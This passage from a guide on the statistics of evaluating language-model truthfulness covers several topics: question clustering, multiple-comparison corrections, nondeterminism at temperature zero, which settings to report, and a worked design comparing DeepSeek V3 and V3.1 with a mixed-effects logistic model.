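B is the between-question variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others. W is the within-question variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to one question. Repetition reduces only the second part. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. These are the standard errors for several designs:

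| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 pp |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 pp |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.3 pp |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 pp |

For a fixed total number of answers, new questions are always at least as good as repeats. A single pass through 2,000 questions is better than any number of passes through 500. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce or people have to write and check each one.

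Averaging several answers to each question can help more when comparing two versions than when measuring one. When both versions answer the same questions, much of the variance between questions cancels out, but the randomness in each version's answers remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied many model pairs and found that this randomness was usually larger than the remaining variance between questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points was enough.

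Wang's advice suits a tester who has already used every question and wants to compare two models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, covers a different case, estimating average accuracy when more questions are available. Differences in difficulty between questions do not cancel in such an estimate. On a multiple-choice test, asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a better division of the same budget between questions and prompt wordings.

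Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the low temperature is itself under study. In the example above, a model at T = 0 would always get half of the questions right and the other half wrong. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one answer per question is still 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar trade-off on a test of code reasoning, where the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but the between-question part was larger at 0.2. A lower temperature can also change the average itself. If a model's chances of being right on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its accuracy is 67% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 0.

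### Questions that belong together

The formulas assume that questions are independent. Ten questions about one document are not, because a model that misreads the document may get several wrong. The same is true of the turns of a conversation, translations of one question and repeated answers to it. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If every cluster has m questions and results within a cluster have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

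n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 2,000 questions spread over 400 documents, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 910.

Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the one from the simple formula, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Clustering can also change conclusions about rankings. Kotawala found that a general-knowledge test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models. After allowing for questions on the same subject, it was too small to separate six of the nine.

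One solution is bootstrapping by cluster. The software draws whole documents or conversations at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the difference between the versions. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method but draws all the paraphrases of a question together.

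### Correcting for many comparisons

A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally truthful models has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported differences that are false, which suits a broad search whose findings will be tested again.

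A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the tester made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to all pairs of models so that users cannot correct only for the results they choose to report. Checking results as they arrive and stopping at the first significant one also makes a false positive more likely, so the tester should fix the number of questions in advance.

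### Why T = 0 is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but the same prompt can still produce different text at T = 0. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For instance, a computer may calculate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes to use the hardware more efficiently. One user's logits can therefore change slightly with other people's traffic, even though the same batch would always give the same result.

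The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

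Both birthplaces are correct, so different text need not mean a different error rate. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the changes occur where two tokens are almost equally probable. They affect truthfulness when one of the two tokens leads to a false statement. Messing cites a study in which accuracy at T = 0 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across hardware and software set-ups, but in Roig's test with documents, the average difference between two kinds of hardware was only 0.6 points.

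Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, does not by itself make outputs repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, and that repeatable arithmetic requires suitable serving software. Storing numbers with more digits reduces rounding errors but does not guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project called LLM-42, which enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, to avoid slowing all of them. People who run their own models can use these options, but customers of commercial services usually cannot control batching.

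Even a repeatable run at T = 0 does not show how close the model was to giving another answer. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 51% and a false one 49% produces the same output as a model that gives the true answer 99%. The next version of the first model might give the false answer instead, with almost no change in what it has learned. A tester can distinguish the two models by reading the token probabilities, where the provider supplies them, or by sampling several answers at T = 1.

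### What to hold fixed or report

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance on which settings to record. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The list below combines this guidance with causes of error specific to truthfulness.

| Setting | How it can change the measured rate |
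|---|---|
| Dated snapshot and date of the test | An alias may point to a different model next month |
| Provider and serving software | Companies can run the same weights with different precision or limits on input length |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message | One sentence about abstaining can change most of the replies |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning can help a model recall a fact |
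| Search and other tools | They supply facts the model lacks |
| Length limit | It can cut off an answer, or reduce the number of claims |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) | They control how often improbable tokens appear |
| Safeguards | Filters may block a question or pass it to another model |
| Abstentions and cut-off replies | They change the denominator |
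| Versions of the questions and the grader | Either can change the rate while the model stays the same |

Researchers should decide before the test begins how to count replies that are cut off. Suppose that, of 1,000 replies, 80 are false, 820 are acceptable and 100 reach the length limit before giving an answer. The false rate is 8% of all replies or 8.9% of finished ones, and the failure rate is 18% if unfinished replies count as failures. Low temperatures can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the limit, so the choice of measure could reverse the apparent effect of temperature.

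Changing the model version often changes several of these settings even if the tester doesn't touch them. The new model may have a higher default reasoning effort, which applies when the request doesn't specify one. It may split text into tokens differently, so that a 500-token limit allows a different number of words. It may also not support the old temperature, which is why *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports results for GPT-5-nano only at T = 1. Some of these changes have large effects. In *HalluHard*, turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 lowered its hallucination rate by 5 points, while the upgrade from GPT-5 without reasoning lowered it by 13.

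A tester comparing model versions can match their settings as closely as possible or run each version with its recommended settings. Matching comes closer to isolating the effect of the new weights, while using the recommended settings shows what a customer would experience after upgrading. If the two comparisons disagree, changing one setting at a time will show which setting is responsible, but outsiders cannot do this for settings they cannot see. tairc's *Version Drift* makes this point about the two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023, whose behaviour researchers could compare without knowing whether the weights, the safety rules or the surrounding software had caused the change.

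### A full design: two versions, three temperatures, three tasks

Suppose a tester wants to compare DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on closed-book questions, summarisation and conversation. That makes 18 conditions. Both models are open, so the tester can run them on the same hardware with the same software, keep every other setting fixed and turn search off.

The material comes from 3,200 encyclopedia articles on different subjects, all older than both models. Each article provides three items:

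- A closed-book question about one fact in the article, without the article.
- A conversation with two scripted questions about the same subject, followed by the closed-book question.
- A request to summarise the article in 100 words, with the article supplied.

The conversation task ends with the same question as the closed-book task, so any difference between the two comes from the earlier turns. Scripting the user's questions ensures that both model versions get the same questions, although their own earlier replies will differ.

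The grader judges one claim per output so that the unit is the same across tasks. In the first two tasks, this claim is the answer to the final question, and in a summary it is chosen at random. The main result is the share of outputs whose claim is false, with abstentions counted as not false and reported separately. The tester puts cut-off replies in their own category and repeats the analysis with them counted as failures. For summaries, the grader also records whether the article supports the claim.

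This design is better for comparing changes than for ranking the tasks. Choosing more obscure facts would raise the closed-book rate but might not affect the summaries, so a higher rate on questions would partly reflect the tester's choice of facts. That choice has less effect, though still some, on whether the upgrade helps more on one task than on the other.

The number of articles depends on the hardest effect to detect, which is an interaction. If the upgrade lowers the false rate by 2 percentage points more on one task than on another, the estimate of that difference has twice the variance of the estimated change on one task, because both changes carry sampling error. If versions disagree on 6% of items, as in the earlier figures, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,340 articles. The tester plans three main tests (version, version by task and version by temperature),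 so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/3 and raises the number to about 3,120.

Each model answers every item twice in each condition, for 115,200 outputs in total. The second answer lets the tester separate between-question from within-question variance. At T = 0, it also shows how repeatable the system is, provided the two runs take place under different server loads. A tester who can't run this many outputs should drop the middle temperature before reducing the number of articles, because existing evidence gives little reason to expect a peak or dip at 0.5.

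The tester first runs a pilot on 100 other articles to settle the prompts and the length limit and to check the assumed rate of disagreement, then writes down the analysis plan before running the main test. The International Network's guidance also recommends adjusting prompts on separate data and calls recording the plan in advance best practice.

The same grader marks the outputs from all 18 conditions, with the version and temperature hidden. People then check 200 outputs per condition, including 100 that the grader failed (or all of them if there are fewer) and the rest from those it passed. The tester can use these 3,600 checks to correct each condition's rate for the grader's mistakes and widen its confidence interval to allow for uncertainty in the correction.

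Two further checks test the procedure, following the approach in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The analysis should find no difference between V3's first and second answers at T = 1, because they come from the same model. It should detect a difference when 2% of the correct closed-book answers are replaced with false ones. Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones, so the second check tests the statistics better than it tests the grader.

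### The statistical model

A mixed-effects logistic model can analyse all the outputs together. If p is the probability that the checked claim is false, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + version + temperature + task + version×temperature + version×task + temperature×task + version×temperature×task + u + w

The terms with a × are interactions. Temperature is entered as three categories because its effect may not follow a straight line. The baseline, main effects and interactions together have 18 values to estimate, one for each condition. The last two terms are random effects, which describe variation between items. The term u is the difficulty of an article, and w is the extra difficulty of one article and task for one version. Without w, repeated answers by one version to one item would count as independent evidence about that version, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

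*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used a similar model to compare versions of Gemini on 428 items, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used one to test whether the effect of search interacts with another condition. Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 models and found that it often gave more precise estimates than simple averages, though it required more assumptions.

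The model's assumption that w is equally variable at every temperature fails here, because the two answers will nearly always agree at T = 0 but often disagree at T = 1. The tester should therefore check the main results by bootstrapping whole articles, which does not need the assumption.

A logistic model measures effects as odds ratios, where the odds are p / (1 − p). In the earlier example, the upgrade halves the false rate on both questions and summaries, but it multiplies the odds by 0.38 on questions and 0.49 on summaries, so there is an interaction on this scale. The tester should convert the results back into 18 false rates and also report the differences in percentage points.

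### How to read each result

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| V3.1 has a lower rate, with no sizeable interaction | The upgrade reduces false claims in all three tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1 |
| The effect of version depends on task | Report the upgrade's effect for each task, since an average could hide a task on which it does harm |
| The effect of version depends on temperature | A comparison at one temperature does not settle which version is better at another |
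| The effect of temperature depends on task | Choose the temperature separately for each task |
| All three interact | Report the 18 rates and avoid any general statement about version or temperature |
| False claims fall and abstentions rise by the same amount | The new version is more cautious but may know no more |
| V3 differs from itself in the check at T = 1 | Look for a fault in the procedure before interpreting anything else |

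The Holm correction applies to the three planned tests. Other patterns in the data, such as an effect of temperature only on summaries, are hypotheses for a new test.

A result that is not significant can mean that the effect is small or that the test was too weak to detect it. To tell these apart, the tester chooses in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for example 2 percentage points. If the confidence interval for the effect of temperature runs from −0.7 to 1.1 points, all of it is within 2 points of zero, and the tester can conclude that any effect is negligible for this purpose. If it runs from −2.5 to 2.9 points, the tester can't conclude whether the effect is large enough to matter. Both intervals include zero, so reporting only "no significant difference" would make the two results look the same.
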